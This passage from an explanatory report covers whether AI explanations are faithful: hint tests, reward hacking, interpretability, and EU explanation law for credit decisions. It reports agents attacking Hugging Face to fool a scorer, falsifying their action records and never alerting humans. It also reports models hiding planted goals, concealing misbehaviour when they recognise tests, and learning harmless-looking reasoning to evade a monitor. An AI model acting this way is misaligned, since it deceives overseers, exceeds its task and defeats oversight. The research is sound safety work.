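The fourth condition, soundness, seems out of place because it bears on whether the refusal is justified rather than whether the text is faithful. Barez and colleagues themselves allow that a model can reason badly. A text that openly counted the applicant's surname against her would be unsound but faithful, and she would want to read it.

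### Planting a hint

Testers usually don't know what caused a model's answer, so they create cases in which they know one of the causes:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again, adding a hint that points to a different option.
3. Keep only the cases in which the answer switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

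The disclosure rate is then:

rate = (switched answers whose text acknowledges the hint) / (all switched answers)

The idea goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023), who tested GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They gave the models worked examples in which the correct option always had the same letter. According to Barez and colleagues, the models often chose that letter for the new question too, but their explanations never mentioned the pattern. When the letter was wrong, the models still argued for it in detail, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent.

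In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. As Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026), they found that when a hint had changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. Chains of thought that omitted the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so length is not evidence that an explanation is complete.

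Chen and colleagues also found that rewarding a model for correct answers raised its disclosure rate modestly, but the gains soon levelled off. When models instead learned in training to exploit hints for reward, a form of *reward hacking*, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight reasoning models, which anyone can download. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, all pointing to a wrong answer. Five of the six kinds were written remarks, which changed the model's answer in 10,276 cases. Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the text the model wrote in each case relied on the hint. It judged that 69.7 per cent did, ranging from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not do consistently better than smaller ones.

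These rates are much higher than those from 2025, but they do not show that models have become more open. DeepSeek-R1, which had scored 39 per cent in the earlier test, scored 74.8 per cent in Young's. Barez and colleagues cite a third test, by Chua and Evans, in which it scored 59 per cent. Young suggests that his result differed from the first because his hints were more explicit, his judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and the model may have changed since the first test.

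The choice of judge makes a large difference even when the texts are the same. Young's second method searched each text for telltale words, such as "professor", and passed only the unclear cases to a panel of three language models:

| What the hint claimed | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Rate with word search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
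| An expert professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's hidden data list this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The gap for the professor probably arises because a word search counts any mention of him. A model can write that a professor favours C and that it will work the problem out itself, then answer C. Whether that counts as disclosure depends on what the reader needs. An auditor would at least know where to look, but an ordinary user might believe that the model had reached C independently.

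With Claude Sonnet 4 as judge, the models acknowledged hints that looked like cheating more often than hints that applied social pressure. Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but less than 2 per cent of helpful ones. A comment in the applicant's file that the branch manager thinks her a bad risk would be social pressure, more like the professor's opinion than a stolen answer key. If the pattern carries over to lending, the model's stated reasoning could easily omit that comment.

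Users may also see less than the testers did. A rougher keyword search found the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts but in only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93 per cent and zero. An applicant who receives only the final answer could therefore get a misleading explanation even when the bank holds reasoning text that reveals more.

### What silence about a hint proves

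Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that the hint test treats incomplete texts as unfaithful. Any short text must leave out most of what happens inside a large network. Many of the texts that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures, more than half of them in some models. When they allowed more computation for each question, disclosure of the hint rose to as much as 90 per cent in some settings.

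They also found that a hint can act through a text that never mentions it. For example, the branch manager's comment might lead the model to dwell on the applicant's default and pass over her recent pay rise, and the resulting argument might produce the refusal. The written steps would be real causes of the decision. An engineer could learn something about the model from them, but the applicant would still not know about the comment. Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission does not make the rest of the text false, but it can hinder an applicant who wants to contest the decision as much as a false statement would.

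A high disclosure rate is not conclusive either. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that the test plants one known cue and measures one type of behaviour. A model that always discloses the influence of professors may never disclose the influence of surnames. Testers can also only plant the influences they think of.

Some tests don't use hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models for contradictory answers to ordinary questions. A model may answer "yes" both when asked whether X is greater than Y and when asked whether Y is greater than X, with a plausible argument each time. At least one argument must be wrong, and something other than the facts probably led the model to answer "yes". Reasoning models did better than others on such tests but were still not entirely faithful. The bank could run a similar check by asking which of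 two applicants is the safer borrower, then asking again with their names in the opposite order.

### When the model needs the text

The best defence of chains of thought is that some problems require a language model to do part of its working in text, where a person may be able to read it. A model writes one token at a time, and for each token its signals pass through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it writes something. If a problem needs more steps in sequence than the layers allow, the model has to write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there.

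A model may not need its written reasoning to solve an easy problem. Barez and colleagues describe a test in which testers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's explanation of why √144 is 12. The model still answered 12, presumably because it had memorised the fact or could reach it in another way. Lanham and colleagues cut chains of thought short and inserted mistakes into them, and found that the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task. Such tests are hard to interpret because an edited text may be unlike anything the model would write. The answer may then change because the text is unfamiliar rather than because the model relied on the missing step.

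There is fairly good evidence that a model's answer depends more on its written steps when the problem requires more computation. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), a review of this research, reports this and adds that the dependence is also greater in models trained specifically to reason. Size alone does not have this effect, and larger models without such training tend to reach their answers without relying on the steps they write.

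A chain of thought can also be useful without being complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, caught models cheating on its tests by using simple methods to read their chains of thought. Its *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025) calls the approach promising for detecting reasoning about complex harmful actions. The applicant needs a much more complete account than a monitor does, because she needs to know every factor that counted against her, while a monitor needs only some sign of the plan.

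This defence requires, first, that the task be hard for the *model*. Barez and colleagues cite cases in which models made nonsensical leaps on university competition problems but still gave the correct solution, possibly from memory. A correct answer therefore does not show that the stated reasoning is faithful. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) likewise finds no consistent link between faithfulness and correctness, although models tended to be less certain of their unfaithful answers. Refusing a loan is probably an easy task for a language model, which could recommend refusal straight from the application form. The defence therefore gives least support to the explanations that loan applicants receive.

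Even on a hard task, a model only has to write out the steps it cannot do without writing them down. It might need to write out a long calculation of someone's future debts, but her surname could still change its decision in the last step without appearing in the text.

Training must also leave the model no incentive to hide its reasoning. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment in which Baker and colleagues rewarded models when a monitor found nothing wrong in their chains of thought. The models kept misbehaving but learned to write chains of thought that looked harmless. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026), the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

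Finally, the model has to keep its reasoning in readable text. A looped Transformer passes its signals through the same layers several times, so it can do more calculation before it writes anything. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026) quotes safety experts who worry less about OpenAI's use of this design in Astra than about other companies copying and extending it until people can no longer read the models' reasoning steps at all.

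### Reconstructing an attack

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which Großmann discusses, had an unusually large amount of written reasoning to examine. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining what its agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' original chains of thought, and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged on an unsanctioned message board.

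METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI had set the agents cybersecurity exercises, many of which were accidentally impossible to solve. Within hours, the agents found a way to produce the required answers without solving the exercises. About 700 of them later joined the attack anyway.

The agents' written reasoning suggested that their main aim in the attack was to find out how an automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. They believed the scorer would read the record of their work and fail any agent that had not used the intended method. OpenAI was not running this check, but the agents' belief in it explains why they kept working for days after they had the answers. Without the written reasoning, this belief would have been very hard to discover, and someone who saw only the attack might have concluded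 that the agents wanted to steal answers.

METR examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and classified their stated motives, allowing more than one per agent. Of these agents, 97 cited information about the scorer or access to it, 89 solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 helping other agents. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and a few held back for that reason. A search of all the transcripts found three to six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

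METR says these numbers are uncertain. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to leave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 per cent of the agents in the attack. The reading agents made errors and often accepted the attackers' point of view uncritically. The investigators did not have time to check the count of motives carefully. About 7 per cent of the transcripts also contained action records that the attacking agents had falsified, though METR found only small and obvious attempts.

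OpenAI had withdrawn the internal model behind the other 95 per cent or so of the agents, so the investigators could not run it. They therefore could not change one suspected cause and see whether the behaviour changed, as a hint test does. For example, they could not check whether the same agents would still attack if told that no scorer would read their records. The figure of 97 comes from another model's classification of what the agents wrote.

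Still, the main conclusion seems well supported. In the two days before the attack, most of the activity on the message board was about ways to fool the scorer, which fits the agents' stated motive. The agents also showed little interest in altering their chains of thought, even though they worked hard to falsify the record of their actions. The proportions and the relative weight of motives that appeared together are much less certain.

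### What the texts could have warned of

None of these texts existed when OpenAI decided to start the exercises. An agent writes its chain of thought while it works, so staff can use it as a warning only if they read it before the agent acts. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since begun to examine its agents' reasoning much more closely. This could help staff stop an attack that agents have begun to plan, but they would still need a forecast to decide whether to start the agents at all.

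Texts from earlier runs might have helped predict what the agents would do. OpenAI researchers told METR that the models involved had been improvising unauthorised message boards since at least May. Anyone who knew this could have expected the agents to communicate again, but it was harder to foresee what they would do together. Some agents asked others to risk failing their own exercises to gather information for the group, and several agreed after weighing what they would lose.

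In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators described being taken aback. A commenter in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* wrote that people had long ago predicted the general pattern of ruthless, resourceful behaviour, but said they had made no accurate, detailed predictions of the agents' reasoning themselves. These personal reactions are not a record of forecasts, but they suggest that people who had thought about such risks for years could expect trouble without knowing what form it would take.

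METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions that matter most for future use: whether the attack was part of a broader pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The investigation therefore does not show that these questions are unanswerable, but reading more transcripts may not be enough to answer them. *Would this change your answer?* found many cases in which a model's reasoning stated no false cause but gave no basis for predicting what the model then did.

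## Can researchers tell from a model's internals what it will do?

METR's investigators could not run the model behind most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so they relied mostly on what the agents had written. A developer who still has a model can also record every number it computes between reading a prompt and producing the next word, change some of those numbers, and see whether the answer changes. Mechanistic interpretability is research that tries to work out a network's computations in this way. If it succeeded, developers might find a harmful tendency in a model before the model acted on it.

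### Features

As a language model reads a text, each layer computes a list of numbers, called *activations*, for each token. Researchers hoped for a simple arrangement in which each unit, or neuron, stood for one thing. Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, recounts in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that early work on image models found neurons for cars and for wheels, and that the car neuron responded when wheel neurons in lower layers were active. Anthropic researchers then looked for such neurons in language models. They found a few, but most neurons responded to a mix of unrelated words and concepts.

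The cause is *superposition*. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons if each concept is a direction, meaning a particular pattern across many neurons. Suppose a tiny model has two neurons and three concepts:

debt = (1, 0)

football = (−0.5, 0.87)

Paris = (−0.5, −0.87)

A text about debt, with strength 2, gives the activations (2, 0). To read a concept, we multiply the activations by the concept's own numbers and add the results. This gives 2 for debt and −1 for the other two concepts, which is correct if we count negative readings as zero. The first neuron alone would be ambiguous, because a value of −1 could mean football or Paris. If a text is about debt and football equally, the readings for both fall from 2 to 1, and if all three concepts are equally strong, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works well only when few concepts are active at once.

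In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* tries to find them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the technique as finding sparse, linear reconstructions of activations. If h is the list of activations, the autoencoder computes:

f = ReLU(W · h + b)

ĥ = D · f + c

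Here f is a much longer list of *features*, most of them zero for any given text, and each column of D is the direction of one feature. A common form of training adjusts W, b, D and c to minimise:

|h − ĥ|² + λ · (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The first part favours an accurate reconstruction and the second favours few active features. People or another AI system then name each feature by reading the texts in which it is strongest. Amodei reports that Anthropic found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, but he thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the researchers had found at most about 3 per cent of the model's concepts.

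A feature might accompany an answer without causing it, so researchers also change features to see whether the model's output changes. When Anthropic strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

### Circuits

A *circuit* is a group of features linked so that some activate or suppress others on the way to an answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced circuits in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used a method that a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, sets out in detail:

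1. Train a *replacement model* in which features stand in for most of the original's neurons.
2. Run it on one prompt, adding an error term wherever its numbers differ from the original's.
3. Calculate how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, and drop the small contributions.
4. Group features with related meanings by hand, and draw the links between the groups.
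5. Suppress or swap a group in the original model and check whether the answer changes as the drawing implies.

For example, the model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The drawing showed features for Dallas activating features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce the answer. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". The drawing also showed a direct link from Dallas to Austin, so the model was using a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

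The model adds 36 and 59 using two paths. One estimates the size of the answer. In it, a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activates another for sums near 92. The second path handles only the last digit. There, a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9 promotes answers ending in 5. Together the two paths give 95, the only number near 92 that ends in 5.

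The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens, as children learn at school. The circuit for this prompt contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learns to give explanations by imitating those in its training data but learns to add by a separate process, so its explanation need not match how it adds.

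*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) calls an explanation *behaviourally* faithful if it leads to the same outputs as the model, and *explanatorily* faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The schoolbook method gives the right sum but is not explanatorily faithful, because its steps differ from the model's.

Knowing the steps the model actually uses to add allows predictions that the schoolbook account does not. The feature for adding numbers ending in 6 and 9 was also active in lists of academic references. In one list, the model had to produce the year of volume 36 of a journal founded in 1960, which is 1959 plus 36. When the researchers swapped in a feature for numbers ending in 9 and 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. They could not explain how the model recognises that a reference calls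 for addition.

In another case, the model's internals showed that its written reasoning was misleading. The model had to calculate the cosine of a large number and multiply it by 5, and the user suggested that the final answer was 4. The circuit showed the model working backwards, dividing 4 by 5 to get 0.8 and presenting that as the cosine. When the researchers varied the suggested answer, the model consistently followed it, as this explanation predicted. A hint test can show that a hint changed the answer, but the circuit also showed how the hint changed it.

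### How much the circuits leave out

Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they have tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and even there they think they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The method's error terms have no interpretation. The method also takes as given the model's attention patterns, which determine what information moves from one word to another, so it could not show why the model attended to the user's suggested answer. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) later extended the method to cover attention.

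Gaps of this kind make it hard to interpret a failure to find something. In about half of the rhyming couplets they examined, researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for a rhyming word, such as "rabbit", before it began the line that would end with that word. In the other half, Haiku may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked a feature for the planned word.

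Researchers can explain some very small models well enough to predict where they will fail. In *Understanding Addition in Transformers*, Quirke and Barez (2023) studied a one-layer network trained to add whole numbers. They explained its algorithm in detail and identified a rare kind of sum on which it did badly. But this network does nothing except add, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku uses its addition features for astronomical tables, company accounts and much else.

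Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) found in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* that a small part of a large language model's network, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the top of the model's output distribution, meaning the words it is most likely to write next. This is encouraging for understanding typical answers but less so for safety, because a dangerous answer that appears once in a million requests may depend on words that are not among the likely ones.

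### Models with a planted goal

To test whether a model's internals reveal a hidden tendency, researchers can train a model to have one. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that Marks and colleagues had trained to seek high scores from *reward models*, the automatic scorers that developers use in training. Its training data included a fictional study of these scorers' supposed biases, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate and to poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. Marks and colleagues trained the model to act on some of these biases, and it began to act on others too. They also penalised it for mentioning the biases, so it did not disclose why it behaved this way when asked.

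Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that represented the scorers' biases. It was active in all 100 short prompts formatted as a conversation with an assistant, but in only one of the same prompts without that formatting. The hidden goal had apparently become part of how the model behaves as the assistant, whatever the subject. When asked for a list of law schools, the model ended 98 per cent of its answers with an irrelevant reminder to vote or to call the emergency services. Suppressing the bias features reduced this to 6 per cent.

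These features did not explain all of the model's behaviour. When asked for the best soup ingredient, the model answered "chocolate", but ordinary cooking features contributed most to that answer. Training had apparently created a separate tendency to recommend chocolate. An auditor who removed the goal might therefore leave some of the behaviour it had encouraged.

Lindsey and colleagues knew which goal they were looking for. Amodei describes a harder exercise at Anthropic, in which a red team put a fault into a model and several blue teams had to work out what was wrong. More than one blue team succeeded, and some of them made good use of interpretability tools. This is better evidence that the tools can help people find a fault that nobody has described to them. However, the blue teams knew there was a fault to find, which an auditor of a real product would not know.

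It is also unclear how much interpretability tools add to simply questioning the model. A commenter on *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a 2025 post by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, notes that text-only methods, such as writing the start of the model's answer for it, had also seemed very powerful in auditing research. The commenter worries that this success may not last, because companies train their public chatbots to sound friendly much more carefully than researchers train their test models. In real products, the internals might therefore be more revealing than the text.

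### Sparse autoencoders against a simpler method

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), a Google DeepMind team that included Nanda, tested whether sparse autoencoders were better than existing methods at a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of a Gemma 2 model. They compared the autoencoders with a *linear probe*, which works like a bank's linear scoring model but uses activations instead of income and debts. The probe treats a high score as a sign of harm.

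The team trained both methods on 4,046 prompts, some of which disguised a harmful request, for instance as role play, and tested them on 3,850 prompts with different disguises. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, because the user wanted synonyms for the words in a harmful request rather than an answer to it.

The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the new disguises. A probe that used a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training prompts. A probe that used about 20 features could, but it still did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new disguises. Further training of the autoencoders on conversations closed only about half of the gap. The team also trained a linear probe on ĥ, the autoencoder's reconstruction, instead of on h. It did worse too, probably because the reconstruction had lost information that mattered for detecting harm.

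The autoencoders helped the team notice that its harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in a bracket. But Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, got similar results with simple methods on tasks of this kind. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes how early successes repeatedly disappeared once the researchers found a strong method to compare them with. Smith and colleagues decided to give basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority, though they still expected the autoencoders to be useful for investigating mysterious failures.

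The comparison favoured the linear probe in that someone had already chosen harmful requests as the thing to look for and labelled thousands of examples. A developer who doesn't know what a model might do wrong has no such labels, and sparse autoencoders attracted interest partly because they don't need any. The experiment showed that sparse autoencoders can miss a concept that a simple method can find in the activations. It didn't test whether they can reveal a danger that nobody has thought of.

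### Words the model has not written

A newer technique, the *Jacobian lens*, also works without labels. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026) introduces it as a way to list the words that a model's activations dispose it to write, even if it never writes them. For activations h at a given layer:

J = average of (change in the final layer's activations / small change in h)

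scores for all words = softmax(U · norm(J · h))

J is a table that shows how a small change at this layer affects the last layer, for the current word and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 prompts. The averaging picks out what the activations usually lead the model to write, rather than their effect in one text. U is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for each word, and *norm* rescales the numbers before U is applied.

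The lens showed signs that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had detected a bug in code it was reading, and that it had identified suspicious search results as an attempt to manipulate it. The lens also found words such as "secretly" and "trick" in a model trained to write malicious code, and words such as "reward" and "bias" in one trained to get high scores from reward models.

Words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens's output during tests of the model's alignment, apparently because the model recognised that it was in a test. When the researchers removed these representations, the model sometimes showed malicious tendencies it had otherwise concealed. This matters for forecasting from behaviour, which assumes that a model acts the same way during tests and afterwards. A developer can use the lens to identify tests that the model has recognised, and repeat them with the recognition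 removed. Editing a model's activations may disturb it in other ways, though, so the developer should check whether the unedited model ever shows the same behaviour.

The lens misses much of what happens inside a model. It lists only single tokens, although many concepts need several, and its readings are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Anthropic says in its summary of the research that the representations the lens detects are not involved in most of what a model does. When researchers blocked these representations, Claude still spoke fluently and recalled simple facts, but lost its more complex reasoning. The lens would therefore have a fair chance of revealing a harmful plan that requires such reasoning, but might not reveal a harmful habit. If a bank's language model marks down applicants with certain surnames as automatically as it chooses verb endings, the lens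 could easily miss it.

Developers can also change what the lens shows. The researchers trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, and words such as "honest" appeared in the lens readings. Removing the corresponding representations undid most of the improvement, which is good evidence that they affect behaviour. But if a developer trained a model specifically to produce harmless readings, the model might produce them without behaving well, much as models learned to write harmless-looking chains of thought when a monitor rewarded them for it.

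### Could a scan certify a model?

Amodei hopes interpretability will become something like an MRI scan for AI, a check-up very likely to find a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. He thinks questioning a model is an unreliable way to find deception, and compares it to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. In April 2025 he said Anthropic's goal was to be able to detect most model problems reliably by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years.

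Nanda once shared the view that interpretability was a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards, but no longer does. Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, says Nanda thinks the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". Researchers have no independent record of what a network is computing, so they cannot tell how much they have missed. A model also seems to contain many rare special cases and partly learned behaviours alongside its clear structures. A capable system might learn to arrange its computations so that current tools cannot read them.

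Nanda thinks researchers should still use interpretability as one of several imperfect defences, alongside tests of behaviour and monitoring of the chain of thought. For example, a linear probe, which takes little compute, could monitor every conversation and trigger a more compute-intensive check when it detects something suspicious. Even a mediocre method helps if it tends to fail on different cases from the others.

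The two positions are closer than they look, because they concern different standards. Amodei's stated goal is to detect *most* problems, while Nanda suggests that high reliability might mean something like a 99.9 per cent chance of stopping a catastrophe. Suppose that, before a scan, a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model is dangerous. The scan finds the danger with probability s and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous becomes:

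0.1 · (1 − s) / (0.1 · (1 − s) + 0.9)

If s is 0.3, the chance falls only to 7.2 per cent. If s is 0.9, it falls to 1.1 per cent, and if s is 0.99, to about 0.1 per cent. Lindsey and colleagues place their own method near the low end of this range. They say that finding no problems would probably justify only a very modest change of opinion, since there is a significant chance that the method missed them.

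The developer also has to know s. It can plant faults in test models and count how many the auditors find, but this measures s only for the kinds of faults it planted. Faults that arise naturally in training might look different. Amodei's scan could therefore work well on every known problem and still give no reliable figure for unknown ones.

### Finding a mechanism and ruling one out

To show that a model contains a harmful mechanism, researchers need only find one and intervene on it to show that it affects the model's behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues did this for one model's goal of pleasing reward models, though they knew almost nothing about most of that model's other computations. Deep opacity does not prevent discoveries of this kind.

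Ruling out every harmful mechanism requires a description of the whole model, or at least of every part that could matter. Such a description depends on an assumption that Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the *principle of explanatory optimism*. They conjecture that people can understand the algorithms neural networks learn when they learn to generalise to cases outside their training data, and they argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable without this assumption.

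The one-layer addition model supports the principle, and so does the two-path method in Claude 3.5 Haiku, which is odd but understandable. Neither example shows that people can understand every algorithm in a large model. Even if the principle is true, it covers only computations that generalise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that models may also memorise answers or rely on collections of faulty rules of thumb, and a response to one secret trigger phrase could work in one of these ways.

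They also define explanatory faithfulness over a particular range of inputs, so an explanation that is faithful on the texts researchers tried may not be on a new kind of text. Knowing a mechanism often justifies predictions beyond the cases used to discover it, as the journal references showed, but another mechanism could still take over.

Another commenter on Nanda's post suggests that if researchers understood 99.9 per cent of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception hidden there. If this worked, the developer would no longer need to prove anything about the discarded part. One reply objects that existing explanations account for at most 20 to 50 per cent of even the tiny parts of models they try to explain. Another argues that sparse autoencoders might carry over unwanted behaviour, hidden in the exact strengths of the features or in features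 that do not mean quite what people think.

Nobody today can show from a large model's internals that it contains no harmful mechanism. Better methods might partly change this, because researchers can inspect every weight of a finished model. Such methods could reveal much more about what the model is disposed to do, but not what situations it will encounter. A perfect scan of the agents that attacked Hugging Face might have shown that they were inclined to cheat when they believed a task was impossible, but OpenAI would still have had to foresee that the tasks would be impossible and that the agents would find a way to talk to each other.

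## Do the explanations that law requires help people find and contest errors?

In the European Union, a bank that refuses a loan automatically must explain the refusal clearly enough for the applicant to challenge it, but it doesn't have to give a complete account of the model's internals. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether people could enforce this requirement, until the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) ruled in 2025 that they could. The right protects people only if an explanation helps someone notice a wrong decision. Researchers have tested this in experiments, mostly on people who use a model's advice and less often on people affected by the decisions.

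### Data protection law

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if a law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents, though she may not know what she is consenting to if the system is deeply opaque. When a company relies on the contract or on consent, it must at least let her ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

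Article 22 of the GDPR does not mention explanations. Recital 71, in the preamble, mentions a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached", but recitals only guide interpretation and create no duties on their own. Article 15(1)(h), which is binding, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions, and about the significance and likely consequences of those decisions.

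In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued that these provisions create no right to an explanation of a particular decision. On their reading, a bank could satisfy Article 15 with a general description of its system, such as that it considers income, debts and payment history. Selbst and Powles replied that year that information is meaningful only if it helps people use their other rights. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal learns little from a description that applies equally to every approval.

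Companies could also argue that Article 22 did not apply to them because a person made the final decision. According to *Wissenschaftliches Rechtsgutachten zur Erläuterungspflicht nach Art. 86 KI-VO* (Wendehorst and Dorffner, 2025), a legal opinion for an Austrian ministry, many lawyers thought the article did not cover cases that a person had individually reviewed. This view largely ignored automation bias, people's tendency to go along with a machine. The CJEU limited this argument in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, it held that an automated credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract.

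### The Dun & Bradstreet case

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU ruled on the right to an explanation in a case about a mobile phone contract costing 10 euros a month. The operator refused a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she was not creditworthy enough. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The agency had already given her a score and told her that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. It went to court, claiming that trade secrecy entitled it to tell her nothing more.

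In October 2019 an Austrian federal court ruled that this was not enough. The ruling was final, but the agency provided no further information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had met its obligation. CK went to court again. The new court saw clear signs that the information she had received was false. That information suggested that her credit was very good, yet the assessment used for the refusal had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month.

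The court appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate.

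The CJEU held that Article 15(1)(h) gives people a genuine right to an explanation of how the automated mechanism works and of the result it produced in their case. It reasoned that people cannot effectively contest a decision if they do not understand the reasons for it. The company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, concisely and in plain language, however complex its system is. Loredan writes in *The Legal Architecture of Explainability-by-Design* that the judgment arguably settled the dispute about whether the right exists.

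A company cannot meet this standard just by handing over a formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise or intelligible enough. This rules out Zerilli's "mathematical glass box" as an explanation. The CJEU suggested that in a case like CK's, it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a counterfactual explanation.

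A counterfactual can be true and still mislead. The loan model refuses applicants who have either of two problems, and our applicant has both. If the bank tested only one change at a time, it could truthfully tell her that a higher income would not have helped, and leave her thinking that her income was irrelevant. To help her, an explanation must include combinations of changes.

The Austrian court had also asked whether CK must be able to check that the explanation is true. A false explanation would not satisfy the judgment, because it would not describe what the company actually applied. But the CJEU did not adopt the expert's list, and it gave her no specific method for testing what the agency told her. She can check her own data under a separate part of Article 15, but she may need help from the data protection authority to find out whether those data produced the score. The authority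 can demand from a company all the information it needs for its work.

A company cannot use trade secrecy to refuse an explanation outright. If the agency believes that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed information to the authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever disclosure would endanger a trade secret, because EU law requires a case-by-case decision.

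These rules could still change. In August 2026, the European Parliament was still considering a separate proposal to amend the GDPR (Kowalski, 2026, *AI Act*).

### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds duties for systems it classifies as high-risk, which include most systems for assessing people's creditworthiness. Article 13 requires the company that develops such a system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its outputs, and to supply instructions covering its accuracy, limitations and foreseeable risks. Article 14 requires the company to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limitations, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

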